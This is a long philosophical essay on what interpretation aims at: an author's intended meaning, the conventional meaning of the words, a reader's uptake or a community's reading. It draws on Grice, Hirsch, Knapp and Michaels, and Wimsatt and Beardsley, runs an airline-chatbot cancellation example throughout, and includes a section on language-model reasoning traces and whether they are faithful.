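# Intended, textual, reader-relative and communal meaning as targets of interpretation

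## Four things a reader can be trying to find out

Interpretation is the attempt to say what a text means. Two people may interpret a text differently because they noticed different things in it, or because they are looking for different things: what the author meant, what the words mean, what a reader takes from them, or what a community of readers counts them as meaning. Philosophers, literary critics and lawyers have defended each of these as the proper target of interpretation, the thing an interpreter has to get right. The dispute is much older than computers, but language models, the systems behind chatbots, have added a new kind of case because they write fluent text that perhaps nobody meant.

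Suppose a woman has a flight on Saturday that she booked a month ago. At noon on Tuesday she asks the airline's chatbot whether she can still cancel, and it replies, "You can cancel free of charge within 24 hours." It is unclear which event the 24 hours are counted from.

- The person who comes nearest to having meant something is the clerk who wrote the rule that the chatbot was paraphrasing. He meant 24 hours from booking, so her chance went a month ago.
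- The words mention free cancellation and a period of 24 hours. They do not say when the period begins or ends.
- The customer usually travels with a rail company that lets passengers cancel on the last day before departure. She assumes that the airline does the same, and decides to wait until Friday.
- A hundred other travellers read the exchange, and nearly all of them agree: she asked whether she could still cancel, the answer was yes, and so she has until noon on Wednesday.

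Each of these readings is reasonable, but they would lead the same person to act differently. Whether the customer misread the reply depends on what a correct reading has to match.

### Kinds of meaning

What the clerk meant is speaker meaning, which is what a person means by producing certain words on an occasion. The standard analysis comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice. According to *Meaning and Communication* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker who asserts something intends the audience to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief because of that recognition. The recognition requirement excludes cases where the intention is hidden. Suppose Jones leaves Smith's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect Smith. Jones wants to produce a belief, but he does not mean that Smith did it, because he is hiding his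 intention from the detective. By Grice's standard, the clerk certainly meant something when he wrote the rule, but it is much less clear whether he meant anything by the chatbot's sentence, which he never saw.

Conventional meaning is what words mean by the rules of the language, whoever produces them. It often differs from speaker meaning without causing trouble. "Can you pass the salt?" is by convention a question about ability, and people use it to ask for salt.

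Utterance meaning is what a sentence says when someone produces it in a particular context, with its ambiguities and pronouns resolved. "I am hungry" has the same conventional meaning whoever says it, but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Context-Sensitivity* points out, its content changes with the speaker. Much of the disagreement between the four positions is about utterance meaning. Most parties would accept that something about the occasion can fill the gap after "within 24 hours", but they disagree about what fills it. It might be the intention of whoever produced the words, or the rules of the language applied to the context. Jerrold Levinson, a philosopher of art, instead proposes an informed audience's best hypothesis about the author's intention. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation*, he holds that this hypothesis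 fixes what the utterance means even if it is wrong about what the author meant.

A reading can also matter to someone, which is separate from what it says. E. D. Hirsch, in *The Aims of Interpretation*, calls this significance, meaning a text's meaning in relation to some context beyond itself. If the fare was a week's wages, the airline's reply has great significance for the customer. It has very little for a passenger with a refundable ticket, though both may read it in the same way. The customer's belief that she can wait until Friday is a reading of the reply, whether right or wrong, but the fact that the fare was a week's wages is not part of any reading.

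Some of what people call interpretation may not be a search for meaning. In *Literary Interpretation is Not Just About Meaning*, Lamarque (2024) gives the example of a critic who claims that *Othello* is about male attitudes towards women. In his view, she is looking for what makes the play worth thinking about rather than decoding sentences, and whether Shakespeare intended the theme is beside the point. Lamarque grants that such criticism has to rest on an ordinary understanding of the words and the plot, so his argument leaves theories of meaning a role, but a limited one. It also gives a reason to be careful about applying conclusions about novels to airline replies, or the other way round.

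### The rules of a language and the practice of readers

Textual meaning and communal meaning are similar in that both need a shared language. Course material from the Open University contrasts Grice's approach with one on which the meaning of words depends on the speaker's linguistic community, and a defender of textual meaning can accept that dependence. The two views disagree about what settles the meaning in a particular case. On the textual view, the rules of the language settle what a text says, so its readers may all be wrong about it. On the communal view, a practice of reading settles what the text says, so the practice can't be wrong about it.

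So a strict textualist will say that the airline's sentence leaves the period open, and that the hundred travellers have supplied a starting point that is not there. A defender of communal meaning will answer that competent people supply such things whenever they read a reply to a question, and that the reply therefore does give her until noon on Wednesday. (A hundred travel agents might have agreed on something else, which is an obvious difficulty for this position.)

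Slogans are a poor guide to which kind of meaning a critic has in mind. In *The Intentional Fallacy*, the best-known attack on the appeal to authors' intentions, Wimsatt and Beardsley (1954) declare that a poem "belongs to the public". They mean that the public owns the language, though the phrase sounds like an appeal to communal meaning. They want claims about a poem to face the same scrutiny as any statement in linguistics, so they would not settle such claims by polling readers.

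### Correctness, evidence and use

Three questions are easy to confuse: what makes a reading correct, what counts as evidence for it, and which reading is useful for some purpose.

In *A methodological flaw?*, the philosopher of language Michael Devitt (2019) complains that many of his colleagues confuse what constitutes the meaning of an utterance with how a hearer discovers it. He partly blames the verb "determine", which can mean either finding something out, as when a doctor determines that a patient has measles, or making it so, as the virus does. Devitt uses an example from Mark Crimmins and John Perry (1989), in which a man in Palo Alto, where it is morning, tells someone in London by telephone, where it is evening, "It's exactly 11 A.M." The sentence doesn't name a place, but the listener will reasonably take him to be giving the time in Palo Alto. If the man for some crazy reason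 had London in mind, then on Devitt's view he spoke about London, regardless of what the listener inferred.

The missing place in this call is like the missing starting point in the airline's reply. Devitt's own answer to the question of correctness is that the speaker alone constitutes the meaning. Defenders of the other targets will reject that answer, but they can still accept his distinction. Perry and Kepa Korta, two of the people he accused of ignoring the distinction, agreed that it was important but denied the charge. They said that by "determine" they had meant the hearer's process of understanding.

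What makes an interpretation correct is a different question from what counts as evidence for it, so no kind of evidence belongs to only one side. Intentionalists hold that a work means what its author intended, or at least that the intention helps to fix the meaning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of them regard the work itself as the best evidence of the intention. They therefore do not have to start from diaries, and an anonymous poem gives them no special difficulty.

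Textualists can also use an author's letters as evidence. Wimsatt and Beardsley sort evidence about a poem by how public it is. Internal evidence is public and comes from grammar, dictionaries and the literature behind the dictionaries. External evidence is private, such as where the poet wrote the poem and to which lady. An intermediate kind concerns the associations that a word had for an author or a circle of friends, which Wimsatt and Beardsley count as part of the word's history and meaning. Biographical evidence, they write, "need not involve intentionalism", since it may show what the author's words meant. Suppose a poet's letters reveal that she and her friends always used "nice" to mean "precise". A textualist learns from this how the word was used in her circle, while an intentionalist learns what she probably had in mind. They may well read the line the same way, and would disagree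 only if it emerged that she had meant something else on this one occasion. Wimsatt and Beardsley admit that the boundaries between their kinds of evidence are not sharp, so a critic can move from the textual target to the intentional one without noticing.

A reading can be useful without being correct. On Tuesday, the customer would be prudent to assume the worst and ring the airline, whatever the sentence means. An engineer repairing the chatbot will want to know what customers take from its replies, including when they misread them.

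A reader's purpose may still affect which target she chooses. Hirsch defends the author's meaning as the norm for interpretation, yet he concedes that nothing in the nature of a text forces a reader to look for it. He says the choice is a matter of ethics, not ontology. But once a reader has chosen to look for what the author meant, whether she has found it is not up to her. Wimsatt and Beardsley allow that practical messages, unlike poems, succeed only if the reader correctly infers the intention. An airline's reply is a practical message, so on their account a reader would have reason to look for an intention behind it, though it is hard to say whose.

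### How a language model produces an output and a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around the model picks a token in line with those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

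P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where everything also depends on the user's question. Say that the airline's chatbot had got as far as "within 24 hours", that the word "of" (on the way to "of booking") then had a probability of 0.55 and a full stop one of 0.40, and that the draw fell on the full stop. The ambiguity entered at that step, and nothing in the step need correspond to a decision to be vague.

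The probabilities come from training. Developers first have the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and adjust its internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers then train it on examples of good replies and use reinforcement learning to make the kinds of answers that score well more likely. The scores can come from people, from other models or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks. Human intentions therefore enter at many points, through the writers of the training text, the raters, the developers and whoever wrote the chatbot's instructions, but none of these people composed the sentence that the customer read.

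An output is the text a model addresses to its user. Many current models first generate another text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* dates the idea to 2022, when researchers found that models gave better answers to simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt contained worked examples or merely asked for step-by-step thinking. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to generate such text themselves. A model generates both the trace and the output one token at a time, and the output continues the question and the trace together. Unlike the output, which goes to a person, the trace goes back into the model, and a person may never see it.

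Researchers ask three questions about a trace that they rarely ask about an output. Suppose the airline's chatbot generated this before its reply: "The rule is 24 hours from booking. The customer seems to be in a hurry, so a short answer is best."

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow a trace, and this one is perfectly legible. Faithfulness is how accurately a trace, read as ordinary prose, describes the process that produced the answer. The remark about the hurry is faithful if signs of hurry in the customer's message led the model to shorten its reply. Causal role is the effect a passage of the trace has on what the model writes next or on its final answer. An experimenter could test for it by running the model many times with and without the remark about the hurry and counting how often "of booking" reappears.

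A trace can have one of these properties without the others. The remark about the hurry might shorten the reply only because brisk sentences tend to precede brisk answers in the training text. It would then have a causal role but describe the process inaccurately. Quanta Magazine describes 2024 work from New York University in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought, so a passage can apparently have a causal role even if it contains nothing to read. How often real traces are faithful is disputed. The definition of faithfulness also assumes a particular target of interpretation, since it compares the process with the trace read "as ordinary prose". Anyone who doubts that the words in a trace have their ordinary meaning will also doubt the test.

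The choice of target decides whether the customer made a mistake or the airline misled her, and so perhaps who pays for the ticket. With traces, the choice affects whether to trust an answer. In May 2026 a reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open problem in mathematics. The company said that it had released the chain of thought, but according to Quanta Magazine it had released a "rewritten summary" that two human experts had produced with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep raw traces private. The summary is good evidence of what the two experts meant to convey, but much more indirect evidence of what the model did on the way to the proof.

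Mathematicians can check a proof without caring about any of this, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that it is more productive to talk about what the models can do than how they do it. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, partly agrees. AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, is useful although it offers no trace and nobody knows what associations it relies on. But she also wants "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust the systems. Her worry is strongest when nobody can check the answer independently, as with much medical or legal advice. The reader may then have little but the text to go on, and it is tempting to treat a clear English sentence in a trace as a record of what the model did.

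## Intended meaning: what the author meant

On one view, a message means what its sender meant, so a reader who takes it differently has misread it. People often assume this when a message puzzles them and they wish they could ask the sender. Philosophers call the view actual intentionalism because it appeals to the real author's intention. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is still the most popular position in the philosophy of art, probably because of Grice's influence on the philosophy of language.

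### Grice's three conditions

On Grice's analysis, a speaker means something only if he intends to produce a response in an audience, intends the audience to recognise that intention, and intends the response to be based on that recognition. Someone who plants a handkerchief at a murder scene to make a detective suspect its owner fails the second condition, because he wants his intention to stay hidden. Grice illustrated the third with Herod, who presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. Herod openly wants her to believe that John is dead, so he meets the first two conditions. He fails the third because the head would convince her whatever he intended. Grice concluded that Herod openly let Salome know that John was dead but did not tell her.

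If Herod had instead sent a servant to say "John is dead", the words alone would not have proved it. Salome would have believed them because she recognised what Herod wanted her to believe and assumed he was in a position to know. All three conditions would have been met, so Herod would have meant that John was dead.

The third condition is open to doubt. A teacher who writes out a proof wants her class to accept the theorem because of the proof, not because they recognise that she wants them to, yet she surely means that the theorem is true. Grice therefore weakened the intended response. The teacher intends the class to think that she believes the theorem, and they do learn that from recognising her intention. Requiring an audience is also awkward, since people write diaries and mutter to themselves. Not every intentionalist accepts this requirement, as the case of "bububu" below shows.

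Grice's analysis is about what a person means. If Herod's servant garbled the message and said "Joan is dead", Herod would still have meant John, but that would not settle whether the message meant John. An intentionalist about texts has to argue further that a text means what its author meant.

### Hirsch's argument from correctness

Hirsch argued in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967) that critics can call a reading correct only if they judge it against the author's meaning. A string of words usually fits more than one meaning, and grammar and dictionary definitions do not determine which one is meant, so a person has to choose. If each reader chooses, the text can mean different things to different readers, and none of them can be mistaken. The author chose once, and nothing that happens later can change that choice.

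One of Hirsch's examples is Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal", which ends with a dead woman "Rolled round in earth's diurnal course, / With rocks, and stones, and trees." The critic Cleanth Brooks found horror in these lines, because the woman has become as inert as a stone. F. W. Bateson found consolation, because she has joined the life of nature. The words fit both readings, but Hirsch thought Bateson's more probable because Wordsworth in 1799 seems to have regarded rocks and trees as alive. That argument is about Wordsworth's outlook, which seems relevant only if the question is what Wordsworth meant.

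Hirsch argues that a poem's meaning stays fixed and only its significance changes, in answer to the objection that the meaning changes because each generation finds something new in the poem. A recently widowed reader may find Wordsworth's poem unbearable, and a reader in the next century may connect it with the loss of species, but what Wordsworth meant is the same for both. Hirsch says the same about authors who come to dislike their early work. Without this distinction, the author's meaning would change with everyone's reactions and could not be a standard.

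Irony also supports Hirsch's view. When Daniel Defoe published *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*, many readers thought it was a sincere attack on the Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England). It was ironic, and the only ground for saying so seems to be that Defoe intended it that way. Beardsley replied that irony must at least be possible to understand, so an author who cannot imagine anyone catching it has not written ironically. That is a fair limit on what can count as ironic, but it doesn't explain what makes a pamphlet ironic when only some readers catch the irony.

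The weak point in Hirsch's case is his claim that only the author's meaning can give critics a fixed standard. They may well need one, but other things are fixed too. A judge could use the dictionaries and grammar of the year in which a law was passed, and these won't change any more than its drafters' intentions will. Hirsch would answer that the dictionaries still leave several meanings open. Beardsley thought that considering a work's coherence would usually narrow these to one. It has not done so for Wordsworth's poem, because both readings are coherent.

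### The poem on the beach

In their 1982 essay "Against Theory", Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels complained that Hirsch had conceded too much. They ask the reader to imagine walking along a beach and finding the first stanza of the same Wordsworth poem traced in the sand. The reader can read it without thinking about who wrote it. Then a wave washes in and leaves the second stanza below the first. As Bewes explains in *What if?*, Knapp and Michaels allow two explanations. Either an agent capable of intentions made the marks, perhaps the sea itself or the poet's ghost, or the marks came about by accident, in which case they are meaningless and only resemble words.

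Later in the scene, a submarine surfaces, and people in white lab coats climb out and cheer because their experiment has worked. The walker goes back to reading the marks as a poem. According to Knapp and Michaels, she has new evidence of an author but has not changed her ideas about language. When she read the first stanza without thinking of an author, she was taking one for granted.

Knapp and Michaels conclude that "the meaning of a text is simply identical to the author's intended meaning". If the two are identical, neither can be the foundation of the other. Hirsch had urged readers to choose the author's meaning, as if a text already meant something before anyone made the choice. Knapp and Michaels thought that every theorist of interpretation makes this mistake of separating things that cannot be separated, and that critics should therefore give up critical theory. On their view,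 intended meaning is the only target of interpretation, and a critic who claims to be interested in the words and not the author is either looking for the author's intention under another name or not interpreting.

The most damaging objection, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises, is that the beach story may show that marks need an intention behind them to mean anything, but it doesn't show that they mean whatever was intended. Somebody spoke the garbled message about Joan on purpose, so it meets that requirement, yet we still don't know whether it is about John or Joan.

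Richard Rorty objected to the first step as well. *Was This Trip Really Necessary?* reports his argument that it does not matter to interpretation whether an intention is really present, since a reader can treat anything, even a wave pattern, as language. Knapp and Michaels can reply that treating a wave pattern as language means imagining somebody who meant it. But if an imagined author is enough, the target of interpretation becomes an intention that the reader supplies rather than the actual one, which is roughly the position of the hypothetical intentionalists discussed below.

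### Language models and the later debate

The beach scenario seemed a remote possibility in 1982. By June 2023, when *Critical Inquiry* returned to the essay it had published, in *Again Theory* (2023), millions of people were reading fluent text with no obvious author. If the essay's argument is applied strictly, as Katz (2023) summarises it in *Presence in Language Learning Models*, what ChatGPT produces is not really text, and people who take it to mean something are under a delusion, though perhaps a pleasant one. Katz thought this a narrow way to begin, because it leaves little to discuss except whether some kind of intention can be found.

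Underwood (2023), another contributor to the forum, drew the opposite conclusion from the evidence. In *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, he argued that language models imitate large bodies of writing, not individual minds, so their success supports theories that treat meaning as a collective product. He also noted that Knapp and Michaels make odd allies for the technology's best-known critics. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which many humanists had rallied around, criticises language models because their text has no grounding in communicative intent. Saying that words need such grounding implies that meaning and intent are separate, which Knapp and Michaels deny.

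Developers turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT by training it to treat a prompt as an instruction from someone else. Models perform better after such training, so Underwood concluded that even they have to make inferences about speakers and what they want. But intentionalists and their opponents would both expect a system trained on enough writing to learn the regularities in it. So although the success of language models is good evidence that people use words in regular ways, it is rather weak evidence about what makes a reading correct.

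The dispute also arises in law. In *Robotica* (2018), Ronald Collins and David Skover asked whether constitutional protection of speech should cover what computers produce, including search results, and developed an idea of "intentionless free speech". Siraganian replied in *Against Theory, now with bots!* that anyone who tries to separate speech from intention has misunderstood what speech is.

### Can an intention that nobody can ignore be a norm?

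*Action/intention/interpretation/ambition* (Michaels, 2025), a review of two books in the online journal nonsite.org, is the latest contribution to this debate. It defends the view of "Against Theory" with a different account of intention. Michaels thinks his opponents picture an intention as a private event in the author's head that comes before the writing and causes it. On that picture, they can reasonably ask why the contents of one head should matter more than the contents of another. Michaels follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, for whom an intention is part of the description of what a person is doing, and so part of the answer to why she is doing it. On this account, seeing marks as a poem in English is already seeing them as the work of someone who knew English and had the idea of a line of verse, so no further step is needed to get from the poem to the author.

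One of the two books, Jensen Suther's *True Materialism*, agrees that readers cannot do without the author's intention, but adds that they have a responsibility to it. Michaels objects that nobody can have a duty to do what they can't avoid doing. If reading is trying to work out what somebody meant, a person who isn't trying to do that isn't reading at all, so she can't be reading irresponsibly. She does nothing wrong if she looks at a poem and thinks of her grandmother, and is mistaken only if she claims that the poem is about her grandmother.

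In *The Dead End of Intentionalism*, Suther answers that something unavoidable can still be done well or badly. A friend who borrows money and refuses to pay it back is still a friend, but a bad one by the standard he accepted when he became one. Suther thinks reading is similar and gives Paul de Man's interpretation of Shelley's *The Triumph of Life* as an example. De Man treats the poem as an allegory of how readers impose meaning on meaningless signs. This is right only if Shelley constructed the poem as such an allegory, so de Man relies on an intention while arguing that all meaning collapses. According to Suther, this inconsistency harms the reading because it reduces the particular injuries and hesitations of the poem's Rousseau to examples of a general failure.

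Suther also uses Michaels's objection against him. Michaels had said that a joke that gets no laugh still means what the joker meant, and Suther asks what the joker intended. If he intended only to produce some words, he succeeded, but that intention is too minimal to be any help to an interpreter. If he intended to tell a joke, he had to have some idea of what counts as a joke. That depends on other people, so his intention includes a social standard that he can fail to meet. Suther argues that if nobody could fail to do what he intends, nobody could succeed either, and the notion of intention would be empty.

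Michaels and Suther seem to be worried about different failures. Michaels is right that the audience's silence does not change what the joke meant, and his view allows for misunderstanding, which is all that a standard of correctness requires. Suther is right that people need shared practices to have most of their intentions, but it doesn't follow that other people's later reactions determine what someone meant. The real problem with making intention inescapable is that if every reader is already looking for what the author meant, advising them to look for it is useless, and nobody can cite that advice against a court or a critic who proposes to do something else.

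Bewes, whose *Free Indirect* was the other book under review, surprisingly accepts that anti-intentionalism contradicts itself. He denies only that intention has priority. He thinks an author's intentions contribute to the meaning of a work without determining it. He cites *Playing in the Dark*, in which Toni Morrison finds the history of Africans and African Americans legible in Poe, Cather and Hemingway regardless of what they intended. He also suspects that Michaels has stretched the notion of intention to cover every possible account of what a work means, in which case almost anyone could agree with him. He recalls that Knapp and Michaels themselves said the dispute over intention has no practical stakes.

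Knapp and Michaels seem to have renamed the choice of target rather than removed it. Even if "meaning" refers only to what the author meant, the airline's customer can still ask what the clerk had in mind and what his words would convey to most passengers, and the two answers may differ. Somebody has to decide which answer governs her refund, and calling only one of them the meaning doesn't make that decision easier.

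### When intention and convention conflict

Other intentionalists disagree about how much weight the author's intention carries, most clearly when the author's words do not fit what he meant. For example, the clerk who wrote the airline's rule might have meant "within 24 hours of booking" but typed "within 24 hours of departure".

| Version of actual intentionalism | What the rule means | Why |
|---|---|---|
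| Absolute | Passengers can cancel free of charge on the day after booking | The clerk meant this |
| Extreme | Nothing | "Departure" cannot mean booking, and only an intention that fits the words can give them a meaning |
| Modest (or moderate) | Passengers can cancel free of charge on the last day before departure | The clerk's intention failed, so convention takes over, perhaps with help from the context |

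The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Hirsch as the main representative of the extreme view. The view stops authors from meaning anything they like, but it has a serious drawback, since on this view a rule with a wrong word in it is usually just a bad rule. Figurative language is another difficulty. Daniel Nathan, a philosopher of art, argued that extreme intentionalists face a dilemma over irony. If the possible meanings of a sentence always include the opposite of what it literally says, any sentence is ironic whenever its author wants it to be, and the view is absolute after all. If they don't, an ironic sentence means nothing. An extreme intentionalist can avoid the dilemma by letting context determine when an ironic sense is available, but the author's choice then matters less.

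Modest intentionalists avoid both results, but they have to say when an intention has succeeded. Consistency with the text is too weak a test. If Agatha Christie had announced that Hercule Poirot was a Martian in disguise, no sentence in the novels would have contradicted her. Some modest intentionalists therefore require the intention to mesh with the work, meaning it must cohere well enough with how the work is written, and the Martian intention fails this test. Others set a higher standard, under which the author succeeds only if a well-informed audience would be more likely to see the intended meaning than any other that the words allow.

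The choice matters in ordinary cases. Suppose that the clerk himself had typed "You can cancel free of charge within 24 hours" to the customer, meaning 24 hours from booking. His intention fits the sentence, and by the weaker standard it probably succeeds. By the stronger standard it probably fails, because nearly all of the hundred travellers thought that she had until noon on Wednesday. (If the right audience consists of people who know how airlines work, he may succeed after all.)

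Saam Trivedi argued that appealing to an author's intention is either redundant or useless. To know whether an intention succeeded, he reasoned, an interpreter must compare it with the work's meaning. If she can discover that meaning without knowing the intention, she doesn't need the intention, and if she can't, she has nothing to compare it with. Robert Stecker, a modest intentionalist, replied that the comparison is unnecessary, because an interpreter can ask whether the intention meshes with the work, or whether the audience could grasp it, without first knowing what the work means. His reply seems right where the words are ambiguous, which is where intentionalists most need it.

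### Hypothetical intentionalism

Hypothetical intentionalists think a work means what a suitable audience would best guess its author intended, whether or not that guess is right. Airlines often allow free cancellation just after booking and seldom on the last day, so an informed reader of the clerk's mistyped rule would guess that he meant "of booking", and hypothetical intentionalists take that to be the rule's meaning. Absolute intentionalists give the same answer, but hypothetical intentionalists would give it even if the clerk had, for some odd reason, really meant "departure".

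William Tolhurst, who introduced the view in 1979, took the suitable audience to be the one the author meant to address. Swift's *A Modest Proposal* recommends that the Irish poor sell their children as food, but Swift's intended readers knew enough about him and about Ireland to see that he was attacking heartlessness towards the poor. But an author may write for three friends who share a private code, and meaning then becomes as private as it was for the absolute intentionalist.

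Levinson replaced the intended audience with an ideal one, which knows the public facts about the author and the circumstances of the work but not private evidence such as the author's diary. If two hypotheses are equally well supported, this audience should choose the one that makes the work artistically better. An author's intention to write a story and not a shopping list affects how anyone should approach the words, so Levinson treats that intention as part of the context rather than something the audience must guess. The actual author therefore still determines what kind of work it is, but not its meaning.

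Noël Carroll, another intentionalist, finds it odd to hold on to a hypothesis after the author's diary has refuted it. Levinson replies that the best hypothesis fixes what the utterance means and not what the author meant, which is a consistent position. Both accept that the diary reveals what the author meant, but they disagree about whether that is the target of interpretation. Carroll also asks whether a diary becomes public evidence once it is published. For Levinson, the test is what the author appears to have wanted readers to know, so a diary he tried to keep secret doesn't count even if it comes out later. This rule is workable, but to apply it the audience has to form another hypothesis about what the author wanted.

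A second form of the view replaces the real author with an "implied author". Wayne Booth suggested that critics attend to this figure, the person a reader can make out from the work, who may differ a good deal from the person who wrote it. Gregory Currie and Nathan have defended versions of this idea. If a novel seems to express a horror of war, the horror belongs to the author the reader postulates, whether or not the novelist felt it. The novelist's diary can't refute this reading, because the reading makes no claim about what the novelist felt.

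Paisley Livingston objected that two works might look exactly alike although one came from a careful plan and the other from an uncontrolled process. Readers would postulate the same author for both and so miss a difference that matters. A defender can reply, following Kendall Walton, that how a thing looks depends partly on what the viewer knows. Learning from a gallery note that the painter was drunk, for example, can make an orderly canvas look eerie. But then the postulated author changes with information about the real one, which this form of the view was supposed to avoid. Stecker had already remarked that building an author to fit the historical circumstances sounds suspiciously like forming a hypothesis about the historical author.

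Critics who say that hypothetical intentionalism collapses into a rival usually have in mind the value-maximising theory, on which the best interpretation is whichever makes the work most rewarding within the limits of convention and perhaps context. Stephen Davies argued that an audience guessing at an artist's intention will always assume the artist was trying to produce the best work that the words allow, so the two theories recommend the same readings. A hypothetical intentionalist can answer that artists may try to produce the best work they can without foreseeing its best reading. Davies's side replies that the audience would still choose the better reading unless the evidence ruled it out. This problem is serious for novels but much less so for an airline's rules, since no sensible reader assumes that the clerk who wrote them was trying to produce a great work.

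The theory could also collapse into another view, depending on what the ideal audience is allowed to know. If the audience knows everything, including the diary, its best hypothesis about what the author meant will nearly always be true, and the theory becomes hard to distinguish from actual intentionalism. If it knows only the language, convention settles the meaning and the author contributes little. The theory remains distinct only if someone can justify a limit between these extremes. Levinson limits the audience to public facts, which is a natural limit for published work.

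### Hard cases

An absolute intentionalist seems committed to agreeing with Humpty Dumpty, who tells Alice that a word means just what he chooses it to mean. The usual reply is that people can't choose their intentions so freely. Wittgenstein asked whether he could say "bububu" and mean "If it doesn't rain I shall go for a walk". Elmar Unnsteinson, a philosopher of language, explains that a speaker normally can't, because she won't believe that she can get this across by saying "bububu" and so can't intend to do so.

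Michaels thinks the answer can easily be yes. Members of a group that reads Wittgenstein might well say "bububu" to each other and be understood, and other people might pick up the idiom and sometimes get it wrong. One of them might say it to herself while looking at the clouds, without caring whether anyone could understand. Michaels thinks it is enough that she could explain what she is doing. He disagrees with Grice here, because he thinks she can mean something without intending a response from anyone.

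A participant in *Interchange I*, an earlier discussion in the same journal, gives a less friendly example. A driver says "my cloud ran out of gas", and a passer-by offers him a lift to the next service station. The driver has to explain that he meant something else, and that he is a literary theorist trying to prove a point. He can have whatever he likes in mind, but it doesn't have much to do with meaning unless it connects with how people use the words. This is a fair reply to a man who uses a private meaning with a stranger, but it is less convincing against the reading group, which has a small practice of its own.

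Failed intentions are harder for the theory. The absolute intentionalist has to deny that a slip of the pen changes what a text means, and the extreme intentionalist has to say that a text with such a slip means nothing. Modest intentionalists have the most plausible answer, but it lets convention fix the meaning of every text whose author failed. They therefore use two standards, and a reader who doesn't know whether the author succeeded doesn't know which applies.

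People can also be wrong about what they meant. Michaels imagines someone who thinks she was only trying to amuse, and later realizes she was also trying to hurt. He says her intention has not changed, and she now just has a better description of it. So an intentionalist does not have to take an author's word for what the author meant, and can accept unconscious intentions as long as they are the author's.

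Katz considers a teacher who reads a student's essay as an attempt to sound academic by joining together phrases left over from school. This may be the best possible account of the essay, yet the student would not recognise it. Katz asks what kind of intention this could be if the student cannot recognise it. One answer is that much of what the teacher has found explains how the essay came about, not what the student meant by it. Carroll draws a similar line in discussing Jules Verne's *The Mysterious Island*, which portrays a Black servant, Neb, as docile and superstitious. A critic may find that the portrayal reveals racist attitudes Verne would have denied, but she first has to establish what he meant by it, and in particular that he was not being ironic. Bewes would probably count what the portrayal reveals about Verne as part of its meaning, but this disagreement seems to be about the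 word "meaning".

Many texts have no single author. A legislature may pass a bill that three people drafted and most members did not read, and those who read it may have understood it differently. The American legal scholar Max Radin argued in 1930 that such a body has no intention with respect to the words. One reply, which Richard Ekins developed in *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012), is that the members don't need matching thoughts. They share a procedure for adopting a proposal, and the legislature's intention is the plan that the proposal sets out. This reply works quite well for the general purpose of a statute but less well for a doubtful word, because the members usually learn the plan by reading the words, and the plan may be no clearer than the words are. The airline's rule could be a similar case if a clerk drafted it, a lawyer changed a phrase and a manager approved it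 without reading it.

The last difficulty is that nobody can look into an author's mind. Carroll replies that people constantly work out each other's intentions, usually correctly, and he sees no reason why books should be different in principle. Critics of this comparison point out that in conversation one can ask what the speaker meant, whereas a book is more like a monologue. That makes intentions harder to discover, but it doesn't show that they are the wrong thing to look for.

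In a subtler version of the worry, Nathan argues that anyone who produces a work for the public also intends the public to understand it without consulting her intentions. An intentionalist who obeys her intentions should then both consult them and not consult them. Stecker replies that not all artists have this intention. Even those who do may only want the work to stand on its own, without wanting readers to ignore what they meant by it.

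For some texts, the evidence of what the author meant is gone. The author is dead, the drafts are lost and the words fit two readings equally well. An intentionalist can say, as Devitt would, that one reading is still correct even if nobody will know which. That position is coherent, but it is of little use to a court that has to give judgment, or to a passenger who must decide by noon on Wednesday whether to cancel her flight.

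## Textual meaning: what the words say

A court that can't discover what a dead author meant can still ask what the document's words mean in the language the author used. Defenders of textual meaning think readers should ask the same question even when the author is alive, willing to explain and sure of what she meant.

### The intentional fallacy

In "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), the critic W. K. Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley used "intention" to mean the design or plan in an author's mind. They argued that this plan is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging whether a literary work succeeds. They reasoned that if the poet did what he planned, the poem shows what he was trying to do, and the critic has no need to look elsewhere. If he failed, she can learn about the plan only from letters or conversations, where she would be learning about something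 that never got into the poem.

Wimsatt and Beardsley's thesis is about judging poems. The art historian Ananda Coomaraswamy had argued that critics judging a work as art should ask only whether the artist achieved his intentions, and that whether the work was worth doing is a moral question. A skilful murder would then be as great an artistic success as a skilful poem, and Wimsatt and Beardsley thought critics should be able to tell the two apart without appealing to morality. They also applied their argument to the meaning of poems, and Wimsatt said some twenty years later that interpretation had been part of the point from the start.

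One of Wimsatt and Beardsley's examples is a poem by John Donne in which a man asks his love to part from him quietly. He says that "Moving of th'earth brings harmes and feares", but that the "trepidation of the spheares" is far greater and does no harm. A scholar who knew how much astronomy Donne had read took the first phrase to refer to Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun. Wimsatt and Beardsley answered that the earth's orbit is smooth and never stops, so it makes a poor comparison for floods of tears and storms of sighs. An earthquake fits better because it is violent and soon over, which also explains why men reckon what it "did and meant", in the past tense. Donne might have written a stanza about the old and new astronomy, but the fact that he had read about them doesn't show that he wrote one here.

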